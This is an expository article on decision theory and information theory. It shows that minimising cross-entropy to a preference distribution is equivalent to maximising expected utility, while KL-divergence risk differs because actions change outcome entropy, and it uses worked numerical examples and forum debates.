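# Cross-entropy to a preference distribution as a goal: its equivalence to expected utility and its difference from KL risk

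## Log-loss, lotteries and expected utility: what the comparison needs

Cross-entropy to a preference distribution is a way of scoring the plans of an agent, such as a person or a robot. The preference distribution represents the agent's goal by giving more desirable outcomes higher probability. A plan scores well if the outcomes the agent expects from it have high probability under this distribution. Choosing plans by this score is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also compares the distribution of expected outcomes with the preference distribution, and its formula is almost identical, but an agent that uses it can choose differently.

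Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent's preference distribution over them is p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The agent can choose between two actions. One gives A for certain, and the other gives A, B or C with the probabilities in p*. Cross-entropy and KL divergence rank these actions differently.

### From log-loss to KL divergence

The definitions are easiest to see in forecasting, where they have nothing to do with goals. Take a town where 70 per cent of days are dry and 30 per cent wet, and where today's weather gives no hint of tomorrow's. Every evening a forecaster announces a 90 per cent chance of a dry day. The log-loss of a forecast p is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome o that then occurred:

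log-loss = −ln p(o)

Log-loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. This forecaster's loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on a dry day and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats on a wet day. The loss is zero if the forecaster gave probability 1 to what happens, and infinite if the forecaster gave it probability 0. The probability of two independent days is a product, so the log-loss on the pair is the sum of the two losses. Log-loss has several other names, including "surprise", which Levine (2026) uses in *Math for AI Safety*.

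A better forecaster knows the climate and announces 70 per cent every evening. This forecaster's average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61 nats. That number is the entropy of the town's weather. If q is the distribution from which outcomes come, entropy is the average log-loss of q on its own draws:

H(q) = −Σ q(o) ln q(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. Entropy measures how spread out q is. Shannon (1948) pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that it is zero only when one outcome is certain and that, with n outcomes, it reaches its maximum of ln n when all are equally likely. For two kinds of day the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the entropy of the town's weather is close to that of a fair coin toss.

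Shannon also derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. The third requirement concerns choices made in two stages. For example, a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a second draw with chances of 2/3 and 1/3 gives outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the coin toss plus half that of the second draw. Only the entropy formula satisfies all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. Shannon relied little on this derivation and expected the definition to be justified by its consequences.

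The first forecaster's average loss mixes two distributions. The weather supplies the frequencies and the forecast supplies the losses, giving 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76 nats. This is the cross-entropy:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(o) ln p(o)

The overconfident forecaster therefore pays 0.15 nats a day more than the one who knows the climate. That excess is the KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, whose 1951 paper the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* gives as a reference:

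KL(q‖p) = Σ q(o) ln [q(o) / p(o)]

Direct calculation gives the same figure: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If 90 per cent of days in a town were dry and a forecaster always gave a 70 per cent chance of a dry day, the forecaster's excess log-loss would average 0.12 nats rather than 0.15.

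Nothing in these formulas requires p to be a forecast. It can just as well be a preference distribution p*, with q as the agent's prediction of what an action will bring. The relation between the scores is the same in either use, and it follows from adding and subtracting ln q(o) inside the sum:

H(q, p*) = −Σ q(o) ln p*(o)

= −Σ q(o) ln q(o) + Σ q(o) [ln q(o) − ln p*(o)]

= H(q) + KL(q‖p*)

The KL term is never negative, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof takes one line. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

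−KL(q‖p*) = Σ q(o) ln [p*(o) / q(o)] ≤ Σ q(o) [p*(o) / q(o) − 1] = Σ p*(o) − 1 ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outcomes that q allows. Equality holds only if the two distributions are the same. A forecaster therefore cannot beat the true frequencies on average, and cross-entropy can never fall below entropy. If p* gives zero probability to something that q allows, both cross-entropy and KL divergence are infinite.

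### Log-loss as code length

With base-2 logarithms, log-loss is in bits, where one bit is about 0.693 nats. It is then also the number of binary digits needed to write down the outcome in a code designed for the distribution p.

In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a code writes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split an unbroken string of digits back into letters. The codeword lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which equal the log-losses of the letters in bits. The average length is 7/4 bits per letter, which is the entropy of the source. A code that gives every letter two digits uses 2 bits per letter.

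If all four letters become equally frequent but the code stays the same, the average length rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 9/4 bits, which is the cross-entropy. The best code for the new source would average 2 bits, and the extra quarter of a bit is the KL divergence.

Most probabilities are not powers of one half, and codewords have whole-number lengths, so a code usually has to round lengths up. According to the noiseless coding theorem, as stated in *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), the best prefix-free code has an average length between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. To reduce the remaining waste, Shannon encoded long blocks of letters together, which spreads the rounding over the whole block.

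The correspondence also runs from codes to probabilities, because short codewords are scarce. Only two binary strings have one digit and only four have two, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out, so a code that gives one outcome a short codeword must give others longer ones. Probability is limited in the same way because it must sum to one. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free code with lengths L(o) exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(o)) over all outcomes is at most one. Giving an outcome probability P therefore amounts to encoding it in −log₂ P bits, up to rounding, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) puts it. A preference distribution can then be read as a code that gives desirable outcomes short codewords, and an agent that minimises cross-entropy to it acts to minimise the expected code length of the outcome.

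### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Information theory defines the scores but gives no reason to choose actions by any of them, so the comparison also needs a standard from decision theory.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, treated as an object of choice. The term is technical, as Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, and covers any option whose possible outcomes have probabilities that the decision-maker knows or finds it suitable to treat as known. Both actions in the choice between A, B and C are lotteries, including the one that gives A for certain. Economists call such choices decisions "under risk", meaning only that the probabilities are known. This sense of "risk" is unrelated to KL risk, which is a name for the KL divergence when actions are chosen to minimize it.

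Expected utility attaches a number u(o), the utility, to each outcome and values a lottery by the average of those numbers:

EU(q) = Σ q(o) u(o)

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* give the example of a ticket that pays ten dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected utility is half of u(10) plus half of u(0). Utility need not be proportional to money, so someone may be indifferent between the ticket and four dollars for sure, in which case u(4) is exactly halfway between u(0) and u(10).

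In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for an agent to care about the average rather than the worst case or some mixture of average and spread. Their theorem starts from preferences between lotteries and doesn't assume utilities. In its usual modern form, it rests on four axioms.

The completeness axiom requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. The common defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. An agent that prefers L to M, M to N, and N to L will make a series of trades, paying a little for one of them, and end up with the lottery it started with and less money.

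Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Many people reject this when L is gaining ten pounds and N is death. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-pound note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The independence axiom matters most for the comparison between cross-entropy and KL divergence. Write L ⪰ M for "the agent likes L at least as much as M", and aL + (1 − a)N for the lottery that gives L with probability a and N otherwise. Then for any lotteries L, M and N, and any a greater than 0 and at most 1:

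aL + (1 − a)N ⪰ aM + (1 − a)N if and only if L ⪰ M

The axiom can be illustrated with a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, the agent gets whichever of L and M it chose, and if it lands tails, the agent gets N regardless. The axiom requires the agent to choose between L and M as it would without the coin, because the tails branch is the same for both options. The probability of heads, a, cannot be zero, since the agent's choice would then have no effect. The axiom is plausible in the abstract, but people break it in well-known experiments, and an agent that ranks lotteries by KL risk can break it too.

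Sources differ in which of these assumptions they state as axioms and which they build into definitions. Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities count, so a one-in-eight chance produced by tossing a coin three times is worth the same as one produced by drawing once from an urn. MIT OpenCourseWare defines a lottery as a probability distribution, which already leaves out how the probabilities arose, so the axiom is unnecessary there.

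By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M.

The proof constructs the utility function from gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Each lottery L is exactly as good as some gamble that gives the best outcome with probability t and the worst with probability 1 − t. Continuity ensures that such a t exists, and independence ensures that there is only one. The proof defines this t as the value of L. By independence, replacing each lottery in a mixture of two with its equivalent gamble leaves the agent no better or worse off, so the value of the mixture is the average of the two values, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. A value that averages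 in this way across all mixtures is an expected utility.

If a utility function u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any constant b, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences because both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

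A nonlinear rescaling can change which option someone prefers. Taking the square root of the first set of utilities keeps the three holidays in the same order but raises Bangkok's utility to about 0.87, while the gamble's expected utility stays at 0.75. Someone with these new utilities would no longer be indifferent and would choose a guaranteed trip to Bangkok over the gamble.

The utilities describe the preferences numerically. An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without calculating an expected utility or having any internal state that corresponds to u.

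### Notation for the three objectives

Expected utility is the standard criterion of choice in decision theory and economics. KL risk is part of the score for plans in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing quantities built from surprise. KL risk also appears in KL control, a family of methods that penalise an action by the divergence of its results from a reference distribution.

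The letter a now stands for an action or a whole plan, and o for an observation. The predicted distribution q(o|a) gives the probability that the agent assigns to each observation if it takes a. The preference distribution p*(o) stays fixed whatever the agent does. Preferences can also be defined over states of the world, as in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), and the two versions coincide when the agent observes the state directly. The text below uses preferences over observations, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) does for risk. Logarithms are natural unless the units are given as bits.

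- Expected-utility maximisation chooses the a with the highest Σ q(o|a) u(o).
- Cross-entropy planning chooses the a with the lowest H(q, p*) = −Σ q(o|a) ln p*(o).
- Risk-minimising planning chooses the a with the lowest KL(q‖p*) = Σ q(o|a) ln [q(o|a) / p*(o)].

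## Writing a utility function as a probability distribution

Cross-entropy planning is equivalent to expected-utility maximisation. Every utility function over a finite set of outcomes has a matching preference distribution, under which the two rules rank all actions the same way. Likewise, every preference distribution that gives no outcome zero probability has a matching utility function.

### The proof in both directions

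Suppose first that the agent has a utility function u. Utilities can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. Exponentiating makes them positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one:

p*(o) = exp(βu(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βu(o))

The positive number β is the inverse temperature. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with energy −u. A large β concentrates p* on the best outcomes, and a β close to zero makes it almost uniform.

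Taking logarithms gives ln p*(o) = βu(o) − ln Z. Averaging this over the predicted distribution and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy:

H(q, p*) = −β EU(q) + ln Z

Z depends on the utilities and on β but is the same for every action. Therefore, for every β above zero, an action with higher expected utility has lower cross-entropy, and actions with equal expected utility have equal cross-entropy.

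Now suppose the agent starts with a preference distribution p*. Setting u(o) = ln p*(o) makes the expected utility of an action equal to minus its cross-entropy, so the two rankings agree again. The argument fails for KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the entropy H(q), because H(q) varies from action to action.

Suppose someone has three ways of getting to a wedding. The train is punctual but has a 30 per cent chance of cancellation, the roads are unpredictable, and the bus always arrives late. Arriving on time has utility 2, arriving late has utility 1 and missing the wedding has utility 0. With β = 1, Z is e² + e + 1 = 11.11 and the preference distribution is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). With β = 2, the distribution is (0.867, 0.117, 0.016).

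| Action | On time | Late | Missed | Expected utility | Cross-entropy, β = 1 | Cross-entropy, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 2.14 |

The train ranks first on all three scores and the bus ranks last. Doubling β doubles the gaps between the actions, from 0.1 and 0.3 nats to 0.2 and 0.6, but does not change the order of the actions.

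### Preferences over sequences

An agent that acts over many steps cares about a whole sequence of observations. The proof covers this case if o stands for a complete sequence, but the preference distribution then needs an entry for every possible sequence. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ entries.

Levine uses a more economical version, with one preference distribution over single observations that applies at every step. The utility of a trajectory τ with observations o₁, o₂ and so on is then

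u(τ) = Σ ln p*(oₜ)

where the sum runs over the time steps. Maximising its expected value means minimising the sum of the cross-entropies at each step. The exponential of u(τ) is the probability that the sequence would have if each observation were an independent draw from p*.

As Levine notes, a utility of this form is additive over time and depends only on what the agent observes. It therefore cannot represent some ordinary preferences, such as those of a diner who will eat out twice and wants fish once and pasta once. Under the formula, the utility of fish followed by pasta is halfway between the utilities of two fish dinners and two pasta dinners, so it can never be higher than both. A preference distribution over pairs of dinners can represent this preference by giving the mixed pairs the highest probability.

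### Maximising utility as shortening a description

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, interpreted a preference distribution as a code to give a general account of optimisation.

The account begins with the intuition that optimising something means pushing it from a wide range of starting states into a small range of final ones. A builder can start from many different piles of lumber and still end up with a house, even if someone moves the lumber ten feet to the left. If we describe the state of the world in the code suited to a probabilistic model on which there is probably a house, states with a house get short descriptions and states with loose lumber get long ones, so building the house shortens the description.

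Wentworth's formal version uses two models. The first is the predicted distribution q over the world states that result from the optimiser's choices. The second is the preference distribution p*, which determines the code for those states. A change in the choices counts as optimisation if it lowers the expected code length, which is the cross-entropy. Wentworth proves the equivalence to expected utility by exponentiating utility, and observes that this gives a family of models, one for each β. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence requires the entropy of the world state to be fixed. Where it varies, Wentworth adds variables to the models to make it constant.

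Wentworth suspected that Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, had already said all this. The commenter mattmacdermott confirmed that Friston's score for plans contains the same cross-entropy, and that Friston often builds the preference distribution by exponentiating a utility function.

It is fair to call the algebra trivial, since every utility function on a finite set has a matching p*, and the equivalence therefore rules out nothing that an expected-utility maximiser might do. Wentworth tells readers who find the idea "kind of trivial and obvious" that they have probably understood it. The equivalence also gives no new reason to maximise expected utility, which still has to come from axioms such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Wentworth values the reformulation because it gives utilities a meaning beyond a preference ordering, and hopes it might lead to better foundations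 for a theory of agents.

Another commenter, localdeity, objected to the idea of compression. Suppose a description of the world takes 100 bits, and an agent hates 2⁹⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, chosen at random, and likes all the others equally. Picking out one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits, so the agent can get everything it wants while compressing the world by less than half a bit.

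Wentworth replied that this is as it should be. An agent that likes three quarters of all states has a large target, and satisfying it requires little from other agents. Utility has no natural unit, so nobody can call the gain in utility large when the compression was small. localdeity answered that a third level of utility would provide a unit. If half the liked states have utility 1 and the other half 2, then giving the hated states 0, −100 or −10¹⁰⁰ produces three agents with different preferences, though all three hate the same number of states.

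The two also disagreed about effort. Ten heavy rocks sit in a wall of cubbyholes with ten rows and ten columns. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each goal allows only one arrangement, but the second takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that the description should include the rest of the world, because energy used on the rocks is no longer available for other things. localdeity doubted that this would help in general, because the same energy could turn one huge die or arrange a thousand small ones, and these reduce the number of possible states by very different amounts.

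localdeity's examples do show that counting states is a poor measure of either benefit or effort. They leave the equivalence untouched, because cross-entropy weighs states by utility as well as counting them. In the example with two levels of utility, 0 and 1, the codeword for a hated state is longer than the codeword for a liked one by β/ln 2 bits, which is 1.44 bits for β = 1 and 14.4 bits for β = 10. The figure of 0.42 bits compares the liked states with a code that treats all states alike, and the agent's choices do not depend on that comparison.

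### Unbounded utility

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder problem in the same discussion, which is that some goals have no best outcome. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always prefers one more, but no description can be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it, so optimisation can shorten its description by more.

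That helps with any finite number of paperclips, but if the number has no upper limit, the normalising sum Z is infinite and p* does not exist. Wentworth pointed out that utilities that fall without limit need not cause this problem, because their exponentials approach zero. Utilities that rise without limit do cause it, and so does a constant utility of 1 for every whole number of paperclips, because infinitely many equal positive terms add up to infinity.

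Wentworth's remedy is to cap the number of paperclips and then raise the cap. Let utility equal the number of paperclips and β equal 1. If the number must stay below 10, three paperclips have a code length of 6.46 nats and five have 4.46. If it must stay below 100, the lengths are 96.46 and 94.46. Both lengths grow without limit as the cap rises, but they always differ by 2 nats. One can therefore drop ln Z, the part that grows, and keep the differences. The remaining weights are positive but have an infinite sum, so they form an improper distribution, which statisticians sometimes use as a prior.

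Improper distributions preserve the comparison between any two actions with finite expected utility, but they don't give each outcome a probability, so the goal is no longer a probability distribution. Expected utility also has a problem here. A gamble that yields 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility, so adding one paperclip to every prize makes the gamble better without raising its expected utility.

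### Why the logarithm

For a given p*, the utilities ln p*(o), √p*(o) and p*(o) all rank the outcomes the same way, so choosing the logarithm needs a reason. Ortega and Braun (2009) derive the logarithm in *A conversion between utility and information* from three premises about a function r(x|y), which they call the reward of event x given event y.

The argument's first premise is that rewards are real numbers. Strictly, this limits the argument to events with positive probability, because the resulting formula gives an impossible event a reward of −∞.

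The second is additivity. The reward of two events together is the reward of one plus the reward of the other given the first:

r(x and y) = r(x) + r(y|x)

In Ortega and Braun's example, the reward of having coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of a croissant for someone who already has coffee. A second coffee can be worth less than the first, because its reward is conditional on having the first.

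The third premise is that one event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

From these premises it follows that r(x|y) = k ln P(x|y) for some positive constant k. Ortega and Braun prove it with a chain of n events, each of which has probability p given the earlier ones. By the third premise, events with equal probabilities have equal rewards, so reward is some function g of probability. The whole chain has probability pⁿ, and by additivity its reward is n times that of a single event:

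g(pⁿ) = n g(p)

The logarithm has this property, and only its multiples share it. For any other probability q and a large n, there is an m such that pⁿ lies between qᵐ⁺¹ and qᵐ. Then ln p / ln q lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n. Because g preserves order, g(p)/g(q) lies in the same interval. The interval shrinks to a point as n grows, so the two ratios are equal and g is a multiple of the logarithm.

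The argument depends most on the third premise, which is false as a general claim about probabilities. A patient may think that an operation will probably fail without wanting it to fail. Ortega and Braun defend the premise by taking an observer's point of view. If a system's behaviour makes some histories more likely than others, the observer can describe the likelier ones as those the system prefers. An observer can always do this, but it means attributing preferences very freely. One of their examples pairs a learning agent with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the observer would have to say that the coin prefers heads.

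Ortega and Braun's later papers change the interpretation. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) calls it "teleological", meaning that an event is more probable because it is more desirable. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) applies it to a decision-maker who freely chooses the probabilities of their own behaviour. For an adversary, the paper assumes that more desirable events are less probable, which makes the constant k negative.

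The premise is much more plausible for free choices than for forecasts. But someone who always takes the best option gives every other option probability zero, so the logarithm assigns −∞ to both the second best and the worst. A person's choices reveal how much better one option is than another only if they are partly random, and in the 2011 paper they are random because deliberation uses resources.

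For a preference distribution, the premise is true by definition for single outcomes, but it fails for events that cover several outcomes. Suppose p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for outcomes A, B and C. The event "A or C" has probability 0.7 and reward −0.36, while A alone has reward −0.51. But an agent that ranks A first and C last would rather learn that A has happened than that A or C has. The highest possible reward, zero, belongs to the event that any of the outcomes happens. These rewards therefore make sense as utilities only for single outcomes, which are what the equivalence proof uses.

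The 2009 paper also has a theorem for the opposite direction, from desirabilities to probabilities, using the exponential formula with β. The theorem covers any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit. This is slightly too general, because a constant desirability over infinitely many outcomes makes the normalising sum Z infinite. In other cases, Z is finite only for some values of β. For example, if outcome n has utility −ln n for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., Z is finite only when β is greater than 1.

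### Zeros, scale and coordinates

An ordinary utility function never produces a preference distribution with a zero in it, because exponentials are always positive, but someone who writes p* down directly may include one. If p*(C) = 0, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of C and an action that makes C certain both have infinite cross-entropy, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. This violates the continuity axiom. A very small probability is usually closer to what the agent's designer wants. If p*(C) is one in a million, C has a log-loss of 13.8 nats, so a 1 per cent chance of C adds only about 0.14 nats to the score.

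The exact probabilities in p* also depend on β, which the agent's preferences don't determine. Preferences between lotteries determine utility only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Dividing by Z cancels the constant, but changing the multiplier has the same effect on p* as changing β. For example, squaring each entry of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and renormalising gives (0.783, 0.196, 0.022), which leads a cross-entropy planner to exactly the same choices. Cross-entropy is lowest when A is certain, so the 0.6 does not mean that the agent wants A to happen 60 per cent of the time. The value of β can affect choices when the score includes another term, such as entropy in KL risk.

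When outcomes are continuous, the utility function obtained from a distribution depends on the coordinates used to write its density. Suppose a buyer wants a square table with sides between one and two metres and describes this by a uniform density over side length. The density is 1 throughout the range, so its logarithm, the utility, is 0 and the buyer is indifferent between all the permitted tables. The same distribution has density 1/(2√A) over the table's area A. The logarithm is then −0.69 for the smallest table and −1.39 for the largest, so the buyer now prefers smaller tables.

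A change of units alone is harmless. Measuring the side in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 everywhere, which lowers every utility by the same 4.6 nats. Transformations that stretch some parts of the range more than others are a problem because they change utilities by different amounts.

The solution is to fix a base measure m, a weighting of the possible outcomes that serves as a standard of comparison, and to define utility relative to it:

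u(x) = ln [p*(x) / m(x)]

A change of coordinates multiplies p* and m by the same factor, so the ratio p*/m stays the same. Converting a utility function u back into a distribution gives p*(x) proportional to m(x) exp(βu(x)). Wentworth describes the equivalent step for codes. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so one measures code length up to some small precision dx. But equal steps in a shape's length are unequal steps in its area, so choosing the precision means choosing a base measure.

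A finite list of outcomes also has an implicit base measure, which gives each item equal weight. If we split outcome A, which has probability 0.6, into ten equally probable versions that differ only in a detail the agent doesn't care about, each version has probability 0.06 and utility ln 0.06 = −2.81, which is worse than C's −2.30. Giving each version a base weight of 1/10 restores A's original utility, since ln(0.06/0.1) = ln 0.6 = −0.51.

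### Utility as a probability of success

An older way of turning utilities into probabilities uses no logarithms. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a paper written in 1988, wanted to solve decision problems with software that could only calculate probabilities. The method adds an imaginary event, which can be thought of as success, and rescales the value v of each outcome to lie between 0 and 1:

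P(success | outcome) = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

The expected value of an action then increases linearly with its probability of success. In Cooper's example, values run from −3 to 7, so a value of 4 becomes a success probability of 0.7. Given the evidence, the better of two actions succeeds with probability 0.51. Undoing the rescaling gives its expected value, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, which dates from 1992, Shachter and Peot (2013) treat the decision as a random variable with equal prior probability for each option. They then suppose that success has occurred and infer which decision most probably led to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decision given success is proportional to the probability of success given that decision. The most probable decision is therefore the one with the highest expected utility.

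Success in these methods is a calculating device. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, make it a real event, that of meeting an uncertain target T. A company may not know exactly what its customers require, for instance, but can estimate the probability that a given product will satisfy them. The utility of outcome x is the probability that x is at least as good as the target:

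U(x) = P(x ≥ T)

The expected utility of an action is then its probability of meeting the target, if the target is independent of the outcome. This condition can fail for a nominal return on shares, because high inflation may raise both the return and the amount the investor needs. Bordley and LiCalzi show that the rule satisfies the axioms of Leonard Savage, whose theory resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's but lets agents supply their own probabilities. They also point out that utilities were probabilities from the start, since an outcome's utility was the chance of winning the best prize in a gamble between the best and worst prizes that the agent valued equally to that outcome.

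Targets avoid the problem with coordinates. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) compare a lottery with a random benchmark and note that relabelling the prizes doesn't change the probability of beating the benchmark, provided the relabelling preserves their order. For example, a square table is at least as large as a target table whether one compares sides or areas. But some utility functions over several attributes have no equivalent target, according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*.

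An agent should average ln p* if p* is a preference distribution, but should average the entries themselves if they are success probabilities. The two rules can rank the same options differently. With p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again, averaging ln p* favors getting B for certain over an even gamble between A and C (−1.20 against −1.41), while averaging the entries favors the gamble (0.35 against 0.30).

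| Option | Average of p* | Average of ln p* |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| A or C, each with probability 1/2 | 0.35 | −1.41 |

Averaging p* favours the gamble, but averaging ln p* favours B, because ln p* falls much more from B to C than it rises from B to A. The average of p* is the probability that the outcome exactly matches a target drawn at random from p*.

Both rules maximise expected utility, but for different utility functions, so neither is a mistake in itself. An agent that maximises the average of p* also minimises cross-entropy, but to a different preference distribution. Treating the entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as utilities, exponentiating them with β = 1 and normalising gives that distribution as (0.426, 0.316, 0.258). The gamble's cross-entropy to it is 1.10 nats and B's is 1.15, so a planner that minimises cross-entropy to this distribution would take the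 gamble.

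## Why cross-entropy and KL divergence are interchangeable in learning but not in acting

A weather forecaster and an agent can both minimise cross-entropy, but they control different parts of the formula. The forecaster chooses the distribution inside the logarithm, while the weather determines how often each outcome occurs. The agent's preferences fix the distribution inside the logarithm, and its actions determine how often each outcome occurs. Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by H(q), the entropy of the outcome distribution q. Forecasts don't affect this entropy, so minimising either quantity gives the same forecast, but actions can change it, so the two quantities can favour different actions.

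### The learner's problem

In the town where 70 per cent of days are dry, the entropy of the weather is 0.61 nats regardless of the forecast. Subtracting that constant from each forecast's cross-entropy gives its KL divergence, so the same forecast scores lowest on both measures. This holds even when the correct forecast is unavailable. If the forecaster could announce only a 50 or 80 per cent chance of a dry day, 80 per cent would score 0.05 nats lower on both measures.

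Cross-entropy is easier to estimate than KL divergence. The forecaster can estimate cross-entropy by averaging the log-losses of past forecasts, but estimating KL divergence also requires the entropy of the weather, which depends on the unknown true frequencies. Choosing the model with the lowest average log-loss on a dataset is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the data the highest probability.

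Log-loss also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster who announces p pays a penalty S(p, o) when o occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the scoring rule S proper if, for all distributions q and p,

Σ q(o) S(q, o) ≤ Σ q(o) S(p, o)

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes q cannot expect to do better by announcing something else. The rule is strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher expected penalty. Log-loss is strictly proper because announcing p instead of q raises the expected penalty by KL(q‖p), which is positive whenever p differs from q, by Gibbs' inequality.

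Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses one of them, the linear score, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. An honest forecaster in the town would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but one who called every day certain to be dry would average 0.70.

The Brier score, like log-loss, is a strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0). The two rules have the same best forecast but can rank bad ones differently. If 70 per cent of days are dry, a forecaster who is always certain of a dry day has an average Brier penalty of 0.30, against 0.37 for one who always gives a dry day a 30 per cent chance. Log-loss ranks the first forecaster worse, because that forecaster's loss is infinite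 as soon as it rains.

### The agent's problem

Now suppose the forecast is always a 70 per cent chance of a dry day, and someone who can control the weather wants to minimise the forecaster's average loss. Making 70 per cent of days dry gives an average loss of 0.61 nats. Making every day dry gives 0.36. The forecast is then wrong about the frequencies, but its loss is lower because the outcome it rated more likely always happens.

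A cross-entropy planner is in the same position as the person controlling the weather. The predicted distribution q enters H(q, p*) only as a set of weights, so the score is linear in q, a property that *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) notes for the expected value of any scoring rule. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. If m is the highest probability in p*, every outcome has a log-loss of at least −ln m, and therefore

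H(q, p*) ≥ −ln m

Cross-entropy is at its minimum only when q puts all its probability on the outcomes that are most probable under p*. For p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), choosing the first outcome, A, with certainty gives a cross-entropy of 0.51 nats, while matching p* exactly gives 0.90. KL divergence ranks the two in the opposite order, with 0.51 for A and zero for the exact match.

Few agents can bring about any outcome distribution they like. Even so, randomising between the available actions cannot achieve a lower cross-entropy than the best single action. Cross-entropy is linear in the outcome distribution, so a mixture's cross-entropy is the weighted average of the actions' cross-entropies. If several outcomes tie for the highest probability under the preference distribution, the planner doesn't care how probability is divided among them.

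Under cross-entropy, p* is therefore a scoring rule, a list of penalties for the possible outcomes, and not a picture of the world the agent wants to create. Whether that rule is proper matters to a forecaster, who chooses p, but not to an agent whose p* is fixed. For example, when the forecast is fixed, Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score for several outcomes is twice the probability the forecast gives to the outcome that occurs, minus a constant. An agent that maximises the expected value of this score makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected linear score, although only the Brier score is strictly proper. Both agents maximise the expected entry of p*, as if the entries were probabilities of success.

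Commenters on Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018) discussed how to read p*. Eli Sennesh, who was working on probabilistic models of the brain, explained that a goal of this kind specifies how often one wants to see each outcome. Another commenter, Bird Concept, objected that someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not 75 per cent apples and 25 per cent oranges.

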